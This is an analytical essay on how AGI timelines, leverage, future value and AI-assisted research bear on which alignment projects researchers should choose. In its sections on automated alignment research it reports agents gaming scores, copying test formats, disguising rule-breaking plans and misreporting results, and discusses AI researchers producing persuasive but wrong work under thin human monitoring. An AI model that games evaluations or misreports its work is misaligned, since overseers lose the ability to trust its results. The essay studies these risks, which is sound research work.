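The figure of 2 was made up. To estimate leverage, a researcher needs a model of how work changes the outcome. One common model starts from *q*, the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives at a given date, and assumes that a unit of work multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the starting odds.

The odds of success are (1 − *q*)/*q*. Let *x* be their natural logarithm, so that multiplying the odds means adding to *x*. The chance of success is then

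$$1 - q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This is the logistic curve, the same S-shape that Cook and Corlouer used for their funder. Its slope is

$$\frac{d(1-q)}{dx} = q(1-q)$$

so a small addition *ε* to *x* raises the chance of success by about *ε* *q*(1 − *q*). Each date also has some probability of being the real one, which gives the weight

$$w(t) = P(t)\, q(t)\,(1 - q(t))$$

Work counts most when the outcome is in doubt, because the factor *q*(1 − *q*) is largest at *q* = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at *q* = 0.1 or *q* = 0.9, and to about 0.01 at *q* = 0.99.

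*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* explains the assumption through a dialogue about a badly run drone company. An investor hopes that security advice could raise the company's chance of building a secure product from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that effort multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against the company are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold, which would still leave them at 200,000 to 1. Effort does much more for a project that starts with a 15% chance, because quintupling its odds would raise that chance to 47%.

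*Success without dignity* argues that AI is in roughly this middle region, where events could go many ways and extra effort is most valuable. If that is true at every plausible date, the *q*(1 − *q*) rule hardly changes anyone's plans, because the factor only varies between 0.21 and 0.25 when *q* is between 0.3 and 0.7. For example, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. After 20 years the risk would be 30% and the factor 0.21. A researcher at *p* = 0.4 who used 50% for the short-timeline world and 30% for the long one would get an effective probability of 0.44 and stay with B.

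The rule matters to people who think the risk depends heavily on the date. Consider an optimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% in the short-timeline world and 10% in the long one, and a pessimist who puts it at 90% and 50%. Both set *p* = 0.4, and both think the risk is 40 percentage points higher if AI arrives early. The table compares four ways they could weight the two worlds.

| What the researcher plans for | Weight | Optimist's effective probability | Pessimist's effective probability |
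|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest world | *P* | 0.40, so B | 0.40, so B |
| Worlds where alignment succeeds | *P*(1 − *q*) | 0.27, so B | 0.12, so B |
| Worlds where it fails | *Pq* | 0.77, so A | 0.55, so A |
| Worlds where work changes the outcome | *Pq*(1 − *q*) | 0.65, so A | 0.19, so B |

The optimist and the pessimist differ only in the last weighting. The optimist thinks an early AGI is the one case where things could easily go either way. The pessimist thinks an early AGI is probably hopeless and that people have a fair chance if it comes late.

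If both researchers plan for the median date, they will both choose B, because at *p* = 0.4 the median falls in the long-timeline world. This approach ignores the 40% chance of the short-timeline world and any difference in leverage between the two worlds.

Planning only for worlds where alignment succeeds doesn't show a researcher where their own work would make the difference. It gives extra weight to dates at which the risk is low, even if the outcome there would have been good without that researcher. AGI probably does arrive later than forecast in those worlds, because humanity may well succeed by buying time, for instance through an agreement to delay AGI. But if the extra years exist only because somebody secures them, a plan that relies on them still needs people to work on securing them soon.

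Each of the one-sided weightings is nearly right in a special case. If catastrophe is almost certain at every date, *q*(1 − *q*) is nearly the same as 1 − *q*, and a researcher who believes this should plan for the worlds where alignment succeeds. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, calls this "playing to your outs". If catastrophe is unlikely at every date, *q*(1 − *q*) is nearly the same as *q*, and the researcher should concentrate on the worlds where things go wrong, which Delaney calls "firefighting". Someone with a low overall estimate of the risk may think most of it comes from unusually early arrivals. In Delaney's illustration, the typical catastrophic world has a date at only the 20th percentile of the probability distribution.

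### When the rule gives the wrong weight

One common mistake is to put an average risk into the formula. Suppose someone says the chance of catastrophe is 50% because alignment will turn out to be either easy, with a 1% risk, or close to impossible, with a 99% risk. In neither case would a little more work achieve much. The right factor is the average of *q*(1 − *q*) over the possibilities, which equals

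$$\bar q\,(1 - \bar q) - \operatorname{Var}(q)$$

where *q̄* is the average risk and Var(*q*) is its variance. Here the factor is about 0.01 instead of 0.25. If a researcher is uncertain in this way about early arrivals but expects a close contest later on, leverage in the short-timeline world is 25 times lower than the simple rule implies.

The rule also applies only to small contributions. A small improvement counts equally whether the chance of success is 10% or 90%, but a breakthrough that multiplies the odds by five raises a 10% chance to 36% and a 90% chance to only 98%. Foundational researchers often hope for a breakthrough, so they have more reason than others to care about worlds where success currently looks unlikely.

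The least realistic assumption is that a unit of work multiplies the odds by the same factor at every date. One more researcher is a larger proportional increase for a field of a hundred people than for a field of ten thousand. Cotton-Barratt's (2015) model in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* accounts for this difference. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, he expects the chance of solving it to rise with the logarithm of the total work on it. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and the value of one extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total.

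He divided the future into "soon", meaning AI of roughly human level within 20 years, and "later", meaning 20 to 70 years away. The relative value of extra work on the two safety problems is

$$\frac{v_S}{v_L} = \frac{p_S}{p_L} \times \frac{n_S}{n_L} \times \frac{r_L}{r_S}$$

where *S* and *L* stand for soon and later, *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total work that people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. His colleagues thought AI was far more likely to come later, but multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable.

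A second version of the model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone enlarges the field by 1% today, it stays 1% larger than it would have been, however long AI takes. Crowding no longer matters, because the contribution grows along with everyone else's. The only other quantity needed is how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much as the earlier one. The ratio is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable.

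Cotton-Barratt designed the two versions to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. He had only five or eight estimates of each quantity. The estimates of how much more work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times, which alone would move the first answer from about 0.5 to 10. The 0.22 is also out of date. A reader who now thinks AGI by 2035 is as likely as AGI in the following fifty years would replace it with 1, and both versions would then favour the early scenario.

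For a single researcher, the choice between the two versions depends on the project. If the field keeps growing by 21% a year, the total work done grows 6.7-fold in ten years. Suppose the long timeline is ten years longer than the short one, and the researcher's work brings in nobody else. Leverage is then 6.7 times as high in the short-timeline world, and the break-even value of *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.13. Project A would be better even on Ord's timeline. But if project B starts a line of research that other people join and extend, its share of the total may stay steady for years, which would keep the break-even value closer to 0.5.

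### What a good outcome is worth

In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor add a factor that the *q*(1 − *q*) rule omits. Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the future that follows is good, and how good it is may depend on when AGI arrives.

The note compares three scenarios, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the world is much like the present one, and one of today's leading American companies very likely achieves full automation first. People worried about AI risk have plenty of money but can't usefully spend most of it in time. In the 2035 scenario, institutions have had years to get used to AI, and China may be ahead. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the safety community has had almost two more decades to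 learn and build up resources.

MacAskill and Taylor separate two ways of doing good. One is to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The benefit is

$$\text{reduction in takeover risk} \times \text{value of the future without a takeover}$$

The other is to improve the future that people get if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Here the benefit is

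$$\text{improvement in that future} \times \text{chance of avoiding a takeover}$$

Most alignment research belongs to the first kind, so its leverage depends partly on the value of the future without a takeover. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a forum version of the note, measures that value on a scale where the future after an AI takeover counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. To simplify, the authors assume that nearly all the value comes from reaching a near-best future, and each estimates the chance of clearing four obstacles on the way. Each row in the table assumes that the obstacles in the rows above it have been cleared.

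| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people having good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
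| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of compromise between value systems | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Resulting value, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and MacAskill's is worth 1.54 times as much. So if a researcher could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would have to lower it by at least 1.29 or 1.54 points in the 2027 scenario for their work to count for more there. Both authors also value the 2035 future well above the 2045 one, by factors of 1.93 and 1.58. (Taylor's four percentages for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would lower her factor to about 1.75.)

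Taylor and MacAskill agree fairly closely on these ratios, although Taylor's values are several times MacAskill's. Leverage depends only on the ratios, so people who disagree strongly about how well the future will go can still agree about which dates to prioritise.

Their agreement isn't strong evidence, though. The note attributes the lower value of the 2027 future mainly to extreme concentration of power, but the row for that obstacle improves by only 5% to 8% between 2027 and 2035. Most of the difference comes from the rows on values and moral reflection. Taylor calls her numbers for both rows illegible guesses, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the one on reflection. The low values for 2045 depend largely on the claims that China is more likely to dominate by then and that its dominance would make extreme concentration of power much more likely. A reader who rejects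 either claim would have reason to rate the 2045 future higher.

The authors warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to rank the 2027 future highest. They had expected the latest scenario to rank highest. They regard the main lesson as the conceptual point that anyone comparing dates has to count the value of what they are saving as well as their chance of saving it.

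Factors of 1.29 and 1.54 are also small compared with some of the others. If a researcher's share of the field shrinks as the field grows by 21% a year, their work counts 4.6 times as much in 2027 as in 2035. Dividing by 1.54 or 1.29 still leaves the 2027 scenario ahead by a factor of about 3 or 3.6. If their contribution grows with the field, that advantage disappears, and the greater value of the future in the 2035 scenario puts 2035 ahead. As in Cotton-Barratt's models, the answer depends mostly on whether today's work multiplies.

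### The same timeline, different people

Forethought's advice differs between people for much the same reason. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start now could reduce takeover risk enough in the 2027 scenario to make up for the less valuable future. They advise these people to focus on early dates. If AGI comes that soon, skilled people will be in short supply, because there won't be time to train newcomers or launch large projects.

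Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because they can invest their money while they wait and more organisations will exist to receive it. A slower transition might also allow a long period when people can pay for human-level AI researchers that are still under control. Funders could spend far more on these systems than on hiring people, because a funder who can employ one such system can employ thousands.

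For people who want to improve futures in which AI doesn't take over, the paper tentatively suggests a third answer, which is to focus on dates around 2045. A takeover is less likely in later scenarios, so there is a better chance that their improvements will apply. The paper leaves open whether larger improvements will be possible by then. The safety community will know more, but it may have lost its current close contact with leading companies, particularly if governments or Chinese companies take the lead.

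Delaney also thinks people with identical forecasts should focus on different dates. Staff at leading AI companies and officials in key government posts are well placed to act if AGI comes very soon, while a school student will have far more influence later. In the worked example, an experienced engineer and a new student could both hold *p* = 0.4 and still be right to choose different projects, because the engineer has a higher *k*.

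Delaney finds the arguments for planning for early dates slightly stronger and suggests that people use roughly the 30th percentile of their timeline, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance of AGI. That date is about the start of 2029 on Kokotajlo's earlier distribution and in the first half of the 2030s on Ord's. Delaney admits that this is very simplistic and that in theory people should weigh their impact across all timelines. In the worked example, this means choosing A whenever *p* is above 0.3, which would be right if work counted about 2.3 times as much in the short-timeline world.

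### Starting with the early dates and switching later

One of Delaney's arguments for planning for early dates is that, as with the choice between working and training, it is easier to switch from a plan for an early arrival to a plan for a late one than the other way round. This argument doesn't depend on work having higher leverage if AI arrives early.

The worked example ignored this by assuming that a researcher who chose A would stay with it. Suppose they can move to B after five years if AGI hasn't arrived, and that A followed by B is worth 7 in the long-timeline world, compared with 5 for A alone and 8 for starting B immediately. The value of beginning with A is then

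$$4p + 7(1-p) = 7 - 3p$$

and the break-even value of *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If work also counts twice as much in the short-timeline world, it falls to about 0.14.

The figure of 7 assumes that B suffers little from a five-year delay, but some work suffers a lot. Delaney points out that building a community takes many years and can't be rushed at the end. Some international agreements may also need a long series of steps, and research that has to happen in sequence has the same problem. If the delay reduces B's value so much that switching is worth no more than staying with A, the break-even value goes back to 0.5. In its note, Forethought accepts that work aimed at early dates can build a research community that later turns to other problems, but warns that postponing all long-timeline work has drawbacks.

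Before relying on the option to switch, a researcher should work out what B would lose if they began it in 2031. A project that mainly needs a few months of concentrated thought would lose much less than one that needs ten years of results from several generations of students.

### Weighting dates by when people make the key decisions

All of this treats AGI's arrival as a single deadline. In June 2026, writing for Multiplier, tlevin developed the alternative from the reply to Elmore, which is to ask when humanity will make its most important decisions about AI. Humanity has probably made some of them already and will make others shortly before or after dangerous systems exist. If it gets through that period, it will still have to decide how to use what it has built. Research finished too late to inform one decision may still inform another.

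In the example, a person could start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027, which would make their work 40% more effective through 2036. If AGI arrives at the end of 2033, the assumed median date, they can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. Five years at 1.4 times the impact equals seven years at the normal rate, so the two options have the same total impact.

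tlevin replaced the median with a rough distribution, from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, of how the importance of decisions is spread over time. It puts only 15% of the importance before 2029, although Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028. tlevin then adjusted for leverage, which is higher if AGI comes early because fewer people will be working on the problem and it is easier to predict which companies, techniques and politicians will matter. This adjustment multiplied the weight of years before 2029 by 3 and of years after 2036 by one third. The last two columns below give the total value of each option, scaled so that starting now equals 100.

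| Weighting | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 | Start now | Take the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 100 | 103 |
| The same, adjusted for leverage | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | 100 | 73 |

The multipliers came from a crude reuse of answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. But the conclusion holds even with a multiplier far below 3. With these numbers, starting now is better if work before 2029 counts at least 1.2 times as much as work between 2029 and 2036.

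A more basic problem is that the arguments for tlevin's multipliers are about worlds where AGI comes early, but tlevin applies the multipliers to all early decisions, including those made before 2029 in worlds where AGI arrives in 2040. Few people may be working on AI risk in 2028 in those worlds too, so the argument from neglectedness still partly applies. The argument from predictability mostly doesn't, because in 2028 it would still be hard to guess who will build AGI twelve years later.

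Whether project A or B is better can also depend on which of three defensible readings of Greenblatt's views a researcher uses. He gives automated AI research a slightly better than even chance of arriving within five years, which narrowly favours A. Only about a third of his distribution of decision importance falls within those five years, which favours B. After the adjustment for leverage, the share is about 60%, which favours A again.

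In a footnote, tlevin adds that research aimed at long timelines is a worse bet than the master's degree. If AGI is slow to arrive, a graduate can apply the degree to whatever turns out to matter, but a researcher has to guess now how people will build AGI, and may guess wrong. How much this counts against project B depends on what it studies. A theory designed around one imagined successor to today's models would lose most of its value if that successor never appeared. Work on the obstacles that many alignment approaches share, which Wentworth wants to do, should be less exposed to that risk.

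## Does AI-assisted research change which projects are too slow?

Project B is worth only 1 in the short-timeline world if people have to finish the research themselves, because AGI arrives before they can. But if AI systems become able to do research some time before AGI, they could take over the unfinished theory and complete it much faster than the people who started it.

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that AI-assisted research makes foundational work reasonable even for someone who expects AGI soon, because people can direct AI researchers better when they already understand the possible directions. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda gives them something to put in a prompt, so they can rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov had in mind agent foundations and decision theory, which study how an ideal agent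 would reason and choose. He thought interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted AI were more likely to be useful soon anyway.

Unlike most defences of slow research, this one doesn't need a substantial chance of a long timeline. It needs four other things to be true:

1. AI that can do this kind of research arrives early enough for people to use the results.
2. People can trust what it produces.
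3. Someone with access to the AI and enough computing power points it at this agenda.
4. The AI does better with the unfinished human work than without it.

Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, thought that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. That number is a guess, but modest doubts can produce it. Suppose someone gives each of the first three conditions a 56% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, and thinks the human start accounts for 56% of the finished theory's value. Multiplying the four numbers gives just under 10%.

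In the worked example, B would then be worth 0.8 in the short-timeline world, slightly less than the 1 it already had. The break-even probability depends on how much of B's long-timeline value of 8 survives:

| Share of B's value that survives a short timeline | B in the short-timeline world | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 (B is never worse) |

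For half of the value to remain, each of the four numbers would have to be about 84%. So Nesov can be right that a short timeline doesn't make foundational research worthless, and a researcher who expects a short timeline may still do better with project A.

### The date when AI can do the research

For a project that AI might finish, the AGI date alone is a poor guide. Suppose B needs *N* years of human work, and after *R* years AI researchers take over and work *s* times as fast. The theory is ready after

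$$R + \frac{N-R}{s}$$

years. If *N* is 10, *R* is 3 and *s* is 10, the AI researchers do the last seven years of work in about eight months, and the theory is ready after 3.7 years. That is in time even if AGI arrives in year four. Now suppose AGI arrives in year eight, but AI becomes able to do this research only a month beforehand. The remaining two years of work would take more than two months, so the theory would come too late despite the longer timeline.

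A researcher relying on this argument therefore needs to forecast when AI will be able to do their kind of research and when new results will come too late to help. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts suggest that these two dates could be close together.

AI will also become able to do different parts of research at different times. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the open-ended part in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took a central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits,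 and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing for a conference, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours and never started over. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers rejected the drafts, often for flaws that the human reviewers later found too, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work.

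Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the core team also acknowledge that they doubt runaway self-improvement is imminent. But repeating one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, so a quirk of one model or its software is a less likely explanation. Foundational research needs the same ability to recognize a dead end, usually from less data. AI therefore probably couldn't have taken over project B in mid-2026, and the experiment can't show how soon that will change.

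### Where AI already does well

AI did much better when benchmarks could measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents, again running on Opus 4.8, to reduce ten known problems in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, saw the scores and tried again.

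For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

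This comparison favours the agents because only they could revise their methods. Their best score also came from about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. Chen and Kirchner have Anthropic affiliations, and Anthropic's model did the research. Still, the experiment is good evidence that AI can already do some useful alignment research when people have decided what to measure.

That kind of research resembles project A, which improves an existing technique, more than project B. This weakens Charbel-Raphaël's objection that deep theory takes time away from practical safety work. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training hardware, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. If agents would soon produce A's results anyway, a person who works on A adds less. If this lowers A's value in the short-timeline world from 4 to 2, the break-even probability rises from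 0.5 to 0.75, even though B's value hasn't changed.

In a later test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The early version's alignment score on the ten problems rose to 65%, while the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. AI may therefore be able to help align a slightly stronger successor, at least on problems people already know how to measure. But Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may show up only after an AI has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment research could then speed up less than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

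Anthropic's own figures suggest that the automation of its AI research and development is moving quickly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, introduced an index of how much of this work Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, "led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large portions under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

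Anthropic rated the work from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that the company acknowledged there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Claude could also lead a quarter of a company's research and still be unable to do the open-ended part that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

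METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace of AI R&D, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), makes early automation seem more likely. However, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also raises the possibility that AGI will follow soon after automation, which would leave little time to finish a theory.

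### Trusting the results

Several people who replied to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* thought Nesov had skipped the hardest part. One commenter argued that the AI doing the research will itself be misaligned, and that AI is becoming harder to correct as it gets more powerful. If so, an AI given a theory of alignment to finish could produce something persuasive and wrong.

This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much evidence an honesty test on a current model provides about a future one. If developers train an AI to produce research that people approve of, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Copies of the same AI may also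 share the same blind spots. Ten papers could each provide evidence that a new model is safe, but if they all rest on one false assumption, they provide far less reassurance than ten independent results. In many fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment a developer might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system.

The 2026 experiments are reassuring about simpler kinds of misconduct. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of a test or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, although helper agents misreported results five times and the main agent caught them each time. But these numbers include only detected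 misconduct, so they don't measure how often an AI makes the mistakes that concern Bowkis and colleagues.

People also directly review very little of this work. According to Raj, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main platform at any one time in August. Its monitoring systems flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed about 50 of the most serious cases.

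Foundational research could make the handover safer, depending on what people finish first. It is much easier to check whether a proof follows from a definition than to judge whether the definition captures what we mean by an agent's goals. So when a researcher turns a vague question into a precise mathematical one, people can verify more of the remaining work. Another commenter drew a similar lesson from Nesov's argument, which is that if AI assistance is coming soon, the most important things to develop now are a way to verify an approach and evidence that it could eventually work.

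### Who gets to choose the agenda

Even a trustworthy automated researcher won't finish project B unless somebody asks it to. Someone who replied to Nesov predicted that AI companies' leaders would decide what their automated researchers work on, so agendas they don't respect would make no progress. If that's right, foundational researchers should spend more of their time building credibility and agreement about how their work would help. They should also prepare to supervise AI agents, since companies may want experts to do that as long as AI is better at carrying out research than at managing it.

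A second commenter thought this gave company leaders far too much importance, because no company has a lasting lead and several have plenty of computing power. As long as one of them sells access to a model near the frontier, outside researchers can direct it themselves. The commenter thought these researchers should learn to use AI well in their research instead of trying to persuade executives.

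Others expected this access to end. If AI can do research, companies may keep most of their computing power for themselves. Once their best models become very useful for cyberattacks or for starting profitable businesses, companies may also stop selling them, or sell them only to large, vetted customers. If progress speeds up enough, a model 90 days behind the frontier might trail it by as much as GPT-2 trailed GPT-4.

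Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Kirgis and colleagues, most of them at universities and other organizations outside AI companies, could give Opus 4.8 any question they wanted. But they couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited what it could do in frontier AI research. An outsider who plans to hand a theory to a model should expect that model to be somewhat worse than the ones companies use internally.

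A shortage of computing power can also slow safety research. In one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, or about 12% counting only AI-driven research. Business Today notes that Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort. The shortage may matter less for theory, which needs fewer large experiments, unless finishing the theory requires training and testing models with it.

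### What the human start adds

Suppose AI researchers do take over project B after three years and work at ten times human speed. They would need about eight months to do the remaining seven years of work, compared with a year to do all ten. The three years of human work would therefore save them less than four months, which helps only if AGI arrives between those two finishing times.

The case for starting early therefore depends mostly on whether human work improves the direction of the research. Charbel-Raphaël doubted that today's foundational research is heading in the right direction, and worried that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas in future AI's work. He suggested that it might be better to give it less guidance but of higher quality, perhaps about methods and verification.

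Chen and colleagues tested whether agents do better when a person chooses their starting point. In 30 runs, the agents had to try a human researcher's idea before moving on, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The scores were similar. But the agents in both groups had read the same survey of existing human research, so the experiment didn't test whether human knowledge helps at all. When the researchers removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be partly chance.

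The agents also followed the existing literature closely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, building on one earlier paper. On power seeking, 95% used a standard family of methods that train on preferences between answers. If future AI researchers behave this way, they may pay little attention to an approach that nobody has developed on paper, which supports Nesov. The same behavior also supports Charbel-Raphaël, because the agents could follow a mistaken literature just as closely.

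Some ideas may need so much further work that early human work on them makes little difference. One reader asked whether this was true of a scheme for emulating a human brain without scanning it, since a superintelligence might have to do most of the work. For such ideas, a short, clear account of the problem and the approaches that have already failed may be more useful than several more years of work on the details.

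Charbel-Raphaël also asked whether Nesov's argument was motivated reasoning, since it gives people who already do long-term theory a reason to continue. Another reader called it a way for people to feel better about what they were doing. Neither suspicion shows that the argument is false, but both can be checked against how theorists work. Someone who expects AI to finish their work should do it differently, by writing down failed approaches, settling definitions before working out consequences, stating their reasons for choosing a direction and practising directing AI on small problems. A theorist who accepts Nesov's conclusion but changes nothing about how they work probably hasn't relied on his reasons.

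### Leaving the coding until later

Automation can also be a reason to postpone work. The reply that recommended building credibility also advised delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort compared with other research. At the start of 2025, a technical safety researcher similarly resolved not to start any larger project without a clear reason to do it now. He suggested assuming that coding time halves every year. He judged that half of his 2024 papers were mistimed, although conferences had accepted most of them or probably would.

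He compared the situation to interstellar travel, where a probe launched in 2040 with better engines might overtake one launched in 2025. The comparison is a little misleading, since a researcher, unlike a probe, can switch to better tools mid-project. Someone who starts now will usually still finish first, but may spend months on work that would soon have taken weeks.

Suppose a project needs six months of thinking and then twelve months of coding with today's tools. In a year, new tools will halve whatever coding remains. The finished project is worth 20, and each month spent on other work is worth 1. Over two years, the researcher could follow any of three plans:

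| Plan | Work on the project | Results ready | Total value if any time within two years will do | Total value if people need the results by month 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think and code now, and switch tools when they arrive | 15 months | Month 15 | 29 | 29 |
| Think now, code after the tools arrive | 12 months | Month 18 | 32 | 12 |
| Leave everything for a year | 12 months | Month 24 | 32 | 12 |

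Delaying the coding gains 3, because the researcher has three more months for other work. If people need the results by month 16, the delay loses 17, because the project is then worth nothing. So the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of such a deadline is below 15%. Delaying the whole project for a year saves no more work than delaying only the coding, and it delivers the results six months later.

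Such a deadline needn't be related to AGI. For example, a company might choose the safety training for its next model in month 16, or a government might settle a testing standard. Two researchers with the same AGI timeline could then choose to start coding at different times.

The 2026 evidence supports this argument better than Nesov's, since the agents that failed at open-ended research completed all the engineering. But human code review can still slow a project. At Anthropic, it has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If a researcher has to check everything an agent writes, halving the coding time won't halve the total time. Review would also limit how much AI can shorten Wentworth's 18 months of implementation.

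Some work loses a lot if people postpone it. One of Nesov's readers compared foundational research with research on ageing, where AI may eventually do the analysis but somebody has to collect data over decades first. Alignment has slow processes too, such as getting people to take up a new agenda and learning to judge research ideas. Engineering-heavy results can also help persuade company leaders that an approach is worth pursuing, so a researcher who postpones all coding may have less influence over what the AI works on later.

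## Do alignment difficulty, takeoff speed and AI architecture matter more than the date?

In the worked example, project A is worth 4 if AGI arrives within five years and 5 if it arrives later, while project B is worth 1 in the first case and 8 in the second. Besides the date, these values depend on who else will work on alignment before AGI arrives, how closely AGI will resemble today's models and how much new understanding alignment requires. A researcher who changes their mind about any of these has to re-estimate the values, and may then prefer a different project at the same *p*.

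### Takeoff speed and what other people will do

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect…* (2022) that takeoff speed changes a safety researcher's job. By slow takeoff he means that AI is already a very big deal before anyone builds AGI. His definition differs slightly from the usual one, in which people measure takeoff speed only from the point when AI is roughly human-level.

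If takeoff is fast in his sense, the danger will never look much more obvious than it did when he was writing, so people who already worry about catastrophe will have to do most of the alignment research themselves. They can work as researchers do in an ordinary field, picking a technical problem that somebody has to solve and trying to solve it.

If takeoff is slow, many of the problems of powerful AI systems will appear first in weaker ones, and companies will put a lot of work into solving them. A safety researcher should then look for problems those companies will miss because they aren't cautious or don't plan ahead. To choose a project, the researcher has to predict which problems will be obvious to whom, and when.

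Shlegeris gave the example of debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a person judge an answer, and similar schemes for using AI to supervise AI. He had thought only people preoccupied with alignment would try them. He came to think developers would use simple versions anyway, since anyone who already relies on a model to answer questions will also ask it to check the next model's answers. On this view, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who developed such schemes, had mainly been working out how far the obvious methods can go. Shlegeris wasn't sure whether companies would push the methods that far themselves.

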